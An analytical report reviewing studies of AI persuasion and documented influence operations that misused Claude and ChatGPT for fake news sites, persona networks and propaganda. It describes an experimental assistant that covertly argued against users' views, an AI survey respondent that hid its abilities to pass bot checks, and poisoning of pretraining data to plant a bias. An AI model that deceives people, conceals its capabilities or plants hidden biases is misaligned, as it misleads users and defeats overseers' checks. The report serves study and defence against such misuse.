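Without personal data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was 21.9%, which could be chance. Testing whether personalisation helps requires comparing GPT-4 with personal data directly to GPT-4 without it, because one result can be statistically significant and another not without the two being clearly different. The original paper reported that this difference was significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) explains that this was a calculation error and the correct value is 0.07. The estimated increase in the odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

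In the much larger British study, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, across several methods that included extra training on personal data. The gain is real but only about 5% of the total. Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and using personal data made little difference in the Zurich team's Reddit study.

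Personalising a message can make it less persuasive if it relies on wrong guesses about the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that personalised messages raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A persona that has to infer someone's age and politics from old posts could guess wrong and have the same problem.

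These trials mostly tested the use of survey answers and demographic facts. They did not test knowledge such as a contact's old messages and friendships, which the copied Iranian activist's account could draw on. Such knowledge might be more persuasive, but the small gains from knowing age and party do not show whether it is.

### From opinions to actions

An operator may want people to act, not just agree. In the fourth experiment of the contest with human experts, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

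Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, making the AI more than three times as effective. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is clear. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

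*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with people who had discussed a neutral topic, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

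Methods that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. In the second experiment, the instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine several techniques had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the effects on support and on signing (0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second).

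That evidence is weaker than it sounds because there were so few conditions. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the first correlation is about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second is even less precise. All eight prompts also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation to explain. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. This result is more useful for judging influence operations, because an operation could get supporters to act without changing anyone's mind.

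### Whether it helps to pose as a human

If people discount what a machine tells them, a machine should be more persuasive when it claims to be human. Chen and colleagues tested this on 5,198 participants in the first of their two experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. It told some participants it was an AI and others it was human.

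The claim to be human made no measurable difference. Its estimated effect on support for immigrants' access to benefits, measured on a five-point scale, was 0.00 immediately afterwards and 0.018 five weeks later. The immediate estimate had a standard error of 0.033, so it doesn't rule out an increase of up to about 0.065, or 18% of the chatbot's total effect of 0.363. The result also applies only to the bare claim to be human, not to a false career or an invented trauma.

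Other results point the same way. Waldron describes an experiment in which AI arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking with a human expert. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side than those who believed it was human, although the belief may not have caused the change, since good arguments may have led people to think they were facing an AI. The main use of a false human identity may therefore be to enter conversations where a labelled bot would be barred or ignored.

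Chen and colleagues also found that the chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher, which had an effect of 0.349. In their second experiment, it did no better than real campaign advertisements. The chatbot in the first experiment typically wrote 258 words in the whole conversation, fewer than the models in the contest with champion debaters wrote in an average reply, and its prompt emphasised listening, rapport and compassion. If the volume of claims drives persuasion, this could explain why it only matched the video while those models beat the debaters.

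### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Nearly all these trials paid people to discuss a chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes while it tried to influence them.

Researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against the earlier views of 1,422 of them on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Its instructions allowed it to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other voters used an unmodified assistant, and at the end 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same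 subject.

The outcome was an index of three questions about basic income, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers differ. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the index by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. On that measure, the effect was 1 percentage point for covert persuasion (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points for the open conversation.

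One reason for the gap is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the targeted users' conversations.

The rarity of the assistant's arguments does not fully explain their small effect. Among users who received an argument from the assistant, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Users whose earlier chats suggested more openings for arguments received over twice as many but did not change their views more. Passing remarks seem to persuade less than a full argument. The passages that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words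 from the chatbot in the open conversation.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some covert remarks were weeks old when they measured the covert effect. In the 2025 British study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall to between 0.13 and 0.15, about four times the covert effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned a later survey that could have tested this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

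Users with the covert assistant were slightly more likely than the others to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. They knew from the start that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

### From assistants to fake people

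The trial was designed to test the fear that an AI company could secretly steer users through its assistant. Fake people on social media differ from an assistant in ways that could make them more or less persuasive.

An assistant has to wait for a relevant topic to come up. In the trial, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. A persona can search for threads about abortion and join them, so the main obstacle in the trial hardly affects it. The assistant also had to hide that it was arguing, while a persona has to hide only its identity, because people expect strangers on a political forum to argue. A persona can therefore write several paragraphs with a dozen claims, and its comments could be closer in content to the open conversation than to the covert remarks.

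But the assistant's users had come to it for help and received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. A persona has no such audience, and people can easily scroll past a stranger's long comment about tax. Participants in the trials' open conversations had also agreed to take part and were paid for their time. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

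Neither kind of trial covers everything a persona can do. Unlike an assistant talking with one user in private, a persona can post comments that other people read, and several personas can pretend to agree with each other. The human persuaders and AIs in the British contest were strangers to the participants, so the results may not apply to an account that someone has chatted with for a year. The trials are most informative about people who have begun a conversation and stay for several minutes, because they test that case directly. They provide little evidence of how many people would do so with a fake account.

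### Multiplying by reach

Suppose an operation targets a million people, 1% of them have a real conversation with one of its personas, and each of those people shifts by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If nobody else is affected, the average shift across the million is 0.1 points.

average shift = share who converse × shift per conversation

0.01 × 10 = 0.1 point

Ten thousand people have changed their views noticeably, but the average view across the million has hardly moved. The other rows change one number at a time.

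| Case | Share who converse | Shift per conversation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 10 points | 0.1 |
| Twice as many people targeted | 1% | 10 points | 0.1 |
| Conversations twice as persuasive | 1% | 20 points | 0.2 |
| Estimated maximum, with opponents only | 1% | 26 points | 0.26 |
| One person in ten converses | 10% | 10 points | 1 |
| Only as many converse as joined the covert trial | 0.09% | 10 points | 0.009 |
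| Starting case ten months later, with 14% of the effect left | 1% | 1.4 points | 0.014 |

Targeting two million people instead of one million doubles the number who change their minds but leaves the average the same. Doubling either of the other two factors, the share who converse and the effect on those who do, doubles the result, but the share can realistically vary much more. In the trials, effects on opponents ranged from about 1.5 points for American candidates to an estimated 26 for the most persuasive design, a 17-fold difference. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, or 0.09%, even though they paid participants. Joining a three-month study is a bigger commitment than answering a comment, so a persona might do much better. If one person in ten conversed with it, the share would be more than 100 times as high.

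In most realistic cases, the total effect therefore depends mainly on the share of people who converse with the AI. A better model can make each conversation two or three times as effective, but not a hundred times, because the opinion scale ends at 100 and many people already agree. Those who do converse may also be harder to persuade because, as Velez and colleagues point out, people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be hardest to change.

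A small average effect can still matter in a close election. If the 10-point shift meant that 10 in every 100 people switched their vote, the starting case would produce 1,000 switched votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so in a two-candidate race where all million people vote, the margin would change by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. An operation would do better to concentrate on places where the result is likely to be that close, and it would have to act shortly before the vote, since most of the effect may be gone within months.

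The calculation leaves out people who read an exchange without joining in. If another 20% of the million saw the personas' comments and shifted by half a point, they would add 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 point to the average shift, as much as all the conversations. Both numbers are assumptions, but half a point is far below the 6.9 points a written message achieved in a survey. An operation might therefore gain more from silent readers than from the people who reply.

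## Many personas posing as independent people

One persona can only argue. Several can also make an opinion look common, which may sway people who never weigh the arguments. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. Their case for taking it seriously has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge what is true or acceptable partly by how many independent others seem to agree.
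2. Personas can pass for independent people.
3. They can reach the people concerned.
4. They can last long enough to matter.
5. They can therefore shift opinions and norms.

Schroeder and colleagues describe this and the other harms they foresee as "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. They accept that some trends could limit these harms, as people are moving to smaller online communities, becoming more sceptical of unverified content and relying more on verified outlets. Platforms also have a reason to intervene, because they lose money if users leave. Schroeder and colleagues still expect platforms to manage the problem rather than eliminate it.

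### Ten accounts, one witness

Agreement is good evidence only if people have reached their views separately. Suppose a newcomer to a town thinks it equally likely that a factory has or hasn't polluted the river, and that each resident who looks into it gets the answer right 60% of the time. One resident who says "polluted" multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Ten residents who each looked into it and agree multiply them by 1.5 ten times:

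1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, so the probability is 58 ÷ 59 ≈ 98%

If one operator runs all ten accounts and looked into it only once, they count as one witness, and the probability is only 60%. If the operator would have blamed the factory whatever the river looked like, the posts are not evidence and the probability stays at 50%. A newcomer who takes the accounts for ten residents will be 98% sure in all three cases.

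Real people are rarely fully independent either, since neighbours read the same newspaper and one another's posts. When *n* people each make an estimate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the average is worth as much as this number of independent estimates:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5 between people's judgments, ten people provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people provide only about as much as ten. Social influence had weakened the wisdom of crowds before AI personas arrived, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge, and personas would weaken it further.

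### False majorities in the laboratory

The first premise has the most direct experimental support. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents. Each person discussed a factual claim and a question of values, and rated their opinion and confidence before the chat and after each of four rounds. Some people faced three agents who disagreed with them throughout. Others had two supporters and one opponent, and in a third version the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

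On factual claims, people who faced three opponents changed their ratings sooner and by more, and became confident faster. When the supporters switched sides one by one, people ended up more confident than those who faced a single opponent throughout, as if the growing agreement were new evidence. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of opponents, because three opponents also make more arguments than one. Its clearest result was for how far participants' views moved in either direction, and some moved away from the agents' position. A false majority can backfire if people recognise it. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly.

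Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied a kind of consensus closer to a norm. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired members of a group of 24 described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied how many of the 24 were AI agents and measured how similar the final descriptions were, with 1 meaning identical.

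| AI agents among the 24 | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 |
| 3 | about 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.534 |
| 12 | about 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.725 |

Three agents helped the group agree, mostly by adapting to the humans. With 8 or 12 agents, neither side fully adapted and agreement fell. With 18, the humans adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. The group with three agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and the group with 18 on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The people in the group with 18 agreed less with the final description, even though they used similar words. A majority may change what people say more than what they think, but that could still be enough to change a norm.

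The number of participants implies that there was only one group for each row of the table, so the dip in the middle could be a quirk of two groups. The game also scored people on how well they matched their partners, on a subject nobody had feelings about. The pattern may not carry over to issues such as immigration, where voters aren't scored on agreeing with strangers. If it does, personas would need to be a large share of the voices people hear. An operator could easily supply a third of the commenters on a local planning dispute but would struggle to supply that share of a national platform's users.

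### Looking independent

People and older detection software notice accounts that repeat each other. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI personas can avoid being noticed by using different photographs, slang and posting times. This takes some effort. In the description game, the agents' descriptions were far more alike than those of the human participants, even before the agents had interacted with anyone, because they all came from the same model.

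An operator can make its personas' writing less similar by giving each one a different background. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built AI survey respondents with different ages, incomes, home states and levels of education. Their written answers to the same political question had an average similarity of about 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical, and personas with less schooling made more spelling mistakes. Even with varied wording, a hundred accounts that all take up the same cause in the same week may look suspicious.

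Operators can also use real people. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central hub uses AI to write many versions of a message, and volunteers post them from their own accounts. The volunteers may believe what they post, but readers who count each post as an independent judgment will overestimate support for the message. Proving that each account belongs to a human would not solve this problem.

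### Reach and persistence

The third and fourth premises rest mostly on predictions. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to map social networks, find receptive communities and use tailored appeals to join them. The Russian operation of 2016 showed that finding an audience can be hard. Simulations in which AI agents persuade each other give the persuaders an audience from the start, so they do not test whether agents can find one.

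*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations on networks of 18 to 42 agents. In half of the simulations, one agent argued for a policy over ten rounds. In the other half, a second agent argued against it. After each round, the software gave every other agent a seven-point question about the policy and turned the model's probabilities for the seven answers into a belief score from 0 to 1.

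With a single persuader, 69–83% of the agents in the sparser networks moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader's position, compared with 22–52% in the densest one. When a rival was present, beliefs ended much closer to the answer the model gives without any persona or discussion. This may weaken the whole argument, since real campaigns nearly always have opponents.

These scores measure the beliefs of models, and the researchers did not check them against human data. Unlike a model, a voter has no default answer from training to return to. The researchers also gave the first persuader the most-followed account in each network, whereas a new persona starts with no followers. The simulations used only one or two persuaders rather than a crowd, so they do not test synthetic consensus.

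In *ElecTwit*, Bao (2026) simulated elections in which two candidates and 16 voters, all language models, posted to a single feed that every agent saw. Another model identified 125,254 uses of persuasion techniques in 11 simulations, most often appeals to credibility. This total includes attempts at persuasion whether or not they worked. There were also too few runs to show which model persuades best. One model, for example, won all four of its elections as a candidate in one set of simulations but only two of six in another. The agents also became obsessed with "ink", collectively demanding written proof. Nobody designed this norm, but its emergence among agents does not show that human voters would adopt one from them.

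There is even less evidence about personas that stay in a community for a long time. Schroeder and colleagues worry that such personas could slowly change a community's language and identity, but Lee and Lee's sessions took only about half an hour. The Zurich team's accounts were active on Reddit for four months, although spam filters eventually caught most of them. In one-to-one trials, most of the effect of a conversation faded within months. A group of personas that stayed could keep renewing the effect, but none of these experiments tested this.

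All four premises are most likely to hold in a small community, such as a town's discussion group, where a few dozen personas would be a visible share of the members and regulars would see them every week. For a national electorate, the premise about reach is the weakest.

### Harassment

Harassment is much easier than persuasion because it doesn't have to change anyone's mind, and the target probably reads the messages sent to her. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of personas could send a journalist, politician or dissident tailored abuse and adapt it to her replies, while appearing to be spontaneously angry people. She might leave public life before anyone could show that the campaign was organised.

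They cite no measured case, so this harm is plausible but poorly documented. It is also unclear how much AI would add, because human mobs already drive people offline and a target can often block messages from strangers. The most likely difference is that personas could keep up varied, personal abuse for months at little cost, whereas human attackers tend to lose interest.

### AI respondents in opinion polls

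An opinion poll counts how many people hold a view, so fake respondents can create a false consensus without persuading anyone. Westwood's AI respondent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, made only 10 errors in 6,000 attention checks, which pollsters use to catch bots and careless people. It also hid its abilities, declining 97.7% of the time when given tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting part of the US Constitution.

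Adding one instruction was enough to bias the answers. Without it, 38% of AI respondents preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. That rose to 97% with an instruction to favour Republicans and fell to 1% with an instruction to favour Democrats. The respondents still reported their assigned party affiliation, which would make the bias harder to notice.

Westwood then calculated that it would have taken 10 to 52 such respondents per poll to change who led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is only 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. A careful reader would not have relied on such a narrow lead, but moving the new result outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents.

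Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would also have to get fake members onto a survey panel and have the pollster select them. Polls that recruit people by address or random phone number are probably immune. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, add that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's identity, device and past answers. Their distinction is sound, although one of them works for the survey company Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal *PNAS* rejected their reply.

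In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) examined how common AI respondents already are in online surveys. They first tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people they had met in person, then used the five that best separated the two groups on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people they had met in person.

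Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers rather than AI agents. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. An earlier Prolific-funded study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study's lead author thinks the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots because they were poor, whereas chatbots given the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not examine its detector.

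In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only one agent working without human help escaped detection, and its designer had known all the tests in advance. It took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that humans completed in 8.2 minutes, and it cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money from surveys. But someone trying to distort a poll would not need to make money, and 52 fake respondents would cost about $324 at that price. Getting them onto the right panel and learning its tests would be harder than paying for them.

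### Text planted for other models

Personas can also be used to influence other language models. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could fill the web with invented discussions that other models would then learn from, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". Their example is the pro-Russian Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers filter the network out of its training data, puts it at over 190 websites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its sites repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains. Although the network is not a swarm of personas, it is a useful test of whether volume alone can influence models.

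In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots supported Kremlin disinformation, while 8% cited the network, mostly without endorsing its claims. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones and for counting some answers that flagged the claims as disinformation. Their own test used only 13 questions, all asked on a single day.

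They attribute this to data voids, subjects that reliable sources cover so little that a web search finds little except propaganda. Larger studies are consistent with this. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially when asked general questions about Ukraine. But GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested subjects without mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers.

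For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Citing a source does not mean endorsing it. The share of answers citing these sources did not rise as the election approached, which suggests that the differences between languages come mainly from how the assistants search, not from a campaign timed for the vote.

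A propagandist can still create a data void by inventing a story that no reputable outlet has covered and being the only source on it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. The tactic would work only on people who ask about the story, so its reach would again be limited.

Most of these tests concern what chatbots find when they search the web, but planted text could also enter a model's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. The chance is low because most pages have no comments and filters remove much of the rest. Still, 0.13% of a web-sized collection is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes.

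Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over another. The models learned the preference, but later training as assistants removed much of it. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The effect might be weaker still in commercial models, which are far larger, but extrapolating that far from such small models isn't safe.

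State propaganda influences commercial models through their training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* found that models are more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This comparison across countries is only correlational, but it is one of six studies in the paper. States have this influence because they control large amounts of published news over many years, and a swarm's comments probably could not match that.

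### Real people taken for bots

People who know that fake accounts are common may start to distrust real ones. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could discredit an opponent by falsely calling them a bot, and that some operators of fake accounts might even welcome exposure because it spreads confusion.

In the description game, participants guessed whether some of their partners were human or AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt each partner's wording. They rated partners they took for AI 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale, other things being equal. The difference depended on the guess, so a real person mistaken for an AI would be rated lower too. Such mistakes are easy to make. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators had to choose which of two candidates was human, so everyone who chose the machine also mistook the human for a machine. People reading a forum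 don't have to make that choice.

False accusations can outnumber correct ones even when readers are fairly good at spotting personas. Suppose 20 of 1,000 commenters are personas, and a reader recognises 80% of them but wrongly suspects 10% of the real people. She will suspect 16 personas and 98 real people, so about 86% of the commenters she suspects are real.

Suspicion is useful when it stops people from following a false majority, and it may lead them to more reliable news. But Schroeder and colleagues fear that platforms and users will come to rely on follower counts and verification badges, shifting attention from ordinary people to celebrities and politicians. Private groups could offer better conversation but expose people to fewer opposing views. In the most extreme scenario, which the paper presents only as a possibility, swarms would spread enough doubt about courts and electoral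 commissions to make postponing an election seem acceptable.

Exaggerating the threat is also harmful. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their own influence, and that panic about disinformation can reduce trust in the media and increase support for repressive policies.

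## Documented operations and the audiences they reached

People who run covert campaigns, for the Kremlin and for others, have reasons to exaggerate their influence. Companies that sell these campaigns want customers, and the people who run them want to please their superiors. Many investigators therefore avoid relying on operators' claims and use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The scale sorts campaigns into six categories according to where their content appears beyond the accounts that planted it.

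| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | It stays within one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms but only within the operation's own circle |
| Three | It appears on several platforms, and real communities there pick it up |
| Four | Media outside the social platforms, such as newspapers or radio, carry it |
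| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence |

The scale ranks operations by the kind of channel they reach. It doesn't measure how many people saw the content or whether anyone believed it. A post that a million people see on a single platform stays in Category Two, while a false story that one small newspaper prints can reach Category Four.

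Companies apply the scale loosely. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which described the cloned Iranian activist, covers nine influence operations and rates eight of them: one in Category One, three in Two, three in Three and one in Four. A single operator in rural Bangladesh ran one of the Category Three operations, using software that had Claude invent at least 300 false news stories in Bengali, in batches. The stories were meant for livestreams aimed at people with limited literacy who supported the Awami League, a party that had lost power. Matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels. That is closer to Category Two by the definitions above, so a difference of one category between operations means little.

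### Text for accounts and outlets that people ran

In most of the documented cases, people ran the accounts or outlets and used a model to write the text. The case of LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, shows that text alone can achieve little. The company used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. It sometimes rewrote one source story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which fits a business that changed sides depending on who was paying.

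On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers, and it rated the operation Category Two. Anthropic also says it stopped the operation early, so the rating does not reflect the audience the sites might have reached given years to climb the search rankings.

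In a less successful Kenyan operation, the operator had Claude write posts in batches of exactly 50, worded to look like spontaneous comments. Many praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and the operator used the same template to advertise retail brands. The posts circulated only among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, which put the operation in Category One.

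The same kind of text reaches more people when the operator already has an audience. In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded in 2017. The material favoured Russia and attacked France, and the station presented it as the work of local journalists. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and it recommended which employees to keep. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four, its highest, because local news outlets carried the content and the station broadcast it daily on FM.

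Breakout normally means that content spreads beyond an operation's own accounts. Much of this content did not need to, because Wagner had built the radio station that carried it years before anyone could have used Claude to write for it. The rating therefore reflects the station's value more than the language model's.

Four other users used Claude as a sub-editor for Russian state media. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Moldovan news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Several outlets then ran the same story, which made it look independently confirmed even though it had only one source. The published text that Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went on air. This is the only operation that Anthropic did not rate.

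Operators without an outlet of their own can try to publish in existing ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes an Iranian operation that it calls Bogus Bylines, which posed as Western journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports seven of these personas. The operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch articles, and real media outlets published nearly 100 of them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). That is an average of about 14 published articles per persona.

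The figure counts articles rather than readers, but publishing articles is a more efficient use of a false identity than commenting on strangers' posts. The persona only has to convince one editor, and the outlet then supplies readers who have no particular reason to doubt the author.

In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that gave a street address in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One of those, which three researchers had written for the Migration Policy Institute, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute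 and its publications, and replies asking Substack users to follow the institute's channel.

Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) that the institute's site listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute disputed press coverage in an unsigned statement but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. OpenAI says a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

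The operation's typical posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category Three. Brandt finds its infrastructure more notable than its reach, and OpenAI points out that operators could scale up such assets over time.

The highest-rated operation was a Russian one in Latin America that OpenAI calls Dark Clark. OpenAI put it in Category Five, the first operation it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators appear to have controlled an organisation called the Social Research Center through a persona named Mia Clark. They used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

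Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how the center recruited people in Latin America to do research, apparently without telling them about its Russian connections. Much of what it published seems to have been the recruits' original work. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but the center's false identity deceived employees more than it won over readers.

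Some of the evidence of success also comes from the operators, who said that news outlets had picked up their false narratives. Someone reporting to a superior has an incentive to claim this. The rating suggests that the operation spread widely, but not that AI was the reason.

### Software for managing accounts

In a second group of operations, the operators used the model to build or organise the campaign. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform that managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and targeted voters in Malaysia, and sold access to it. The company loaded the platform with census data and millions of voter records, which it used to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The company also ran an invented news site, Malaysia Pulse, and produced dossiers of made-up allegations against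 an opposition politician.

The platform's dashboards recorded views, likes and other figures in the millions for one senior government official's account. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and even accurate ones would be a poor measure of the audience, because one purpose of the software was to generate fake views. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, but this does not mean he knew about it. Anthropic found no evidence that the operation spread into real communities and rated it Category Two.

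Another operator gave Claude a persona called Deadshot and a file of standing instructions. Across hundreds of sessions, the instructions repeated the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, around the world. Anthropic links this operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It involved about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one to publish human rights reports written for a state. The operator also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group and wrote testimony for two people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council. UN experts had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, but neither speech was to mention the country.

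Anthropic rated this Category Three and said a higher category would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy. In the report's list of trends, it describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. If the two people did speak, they addressed a room of diplomats, an audience that a measure based on public spread would barely count.

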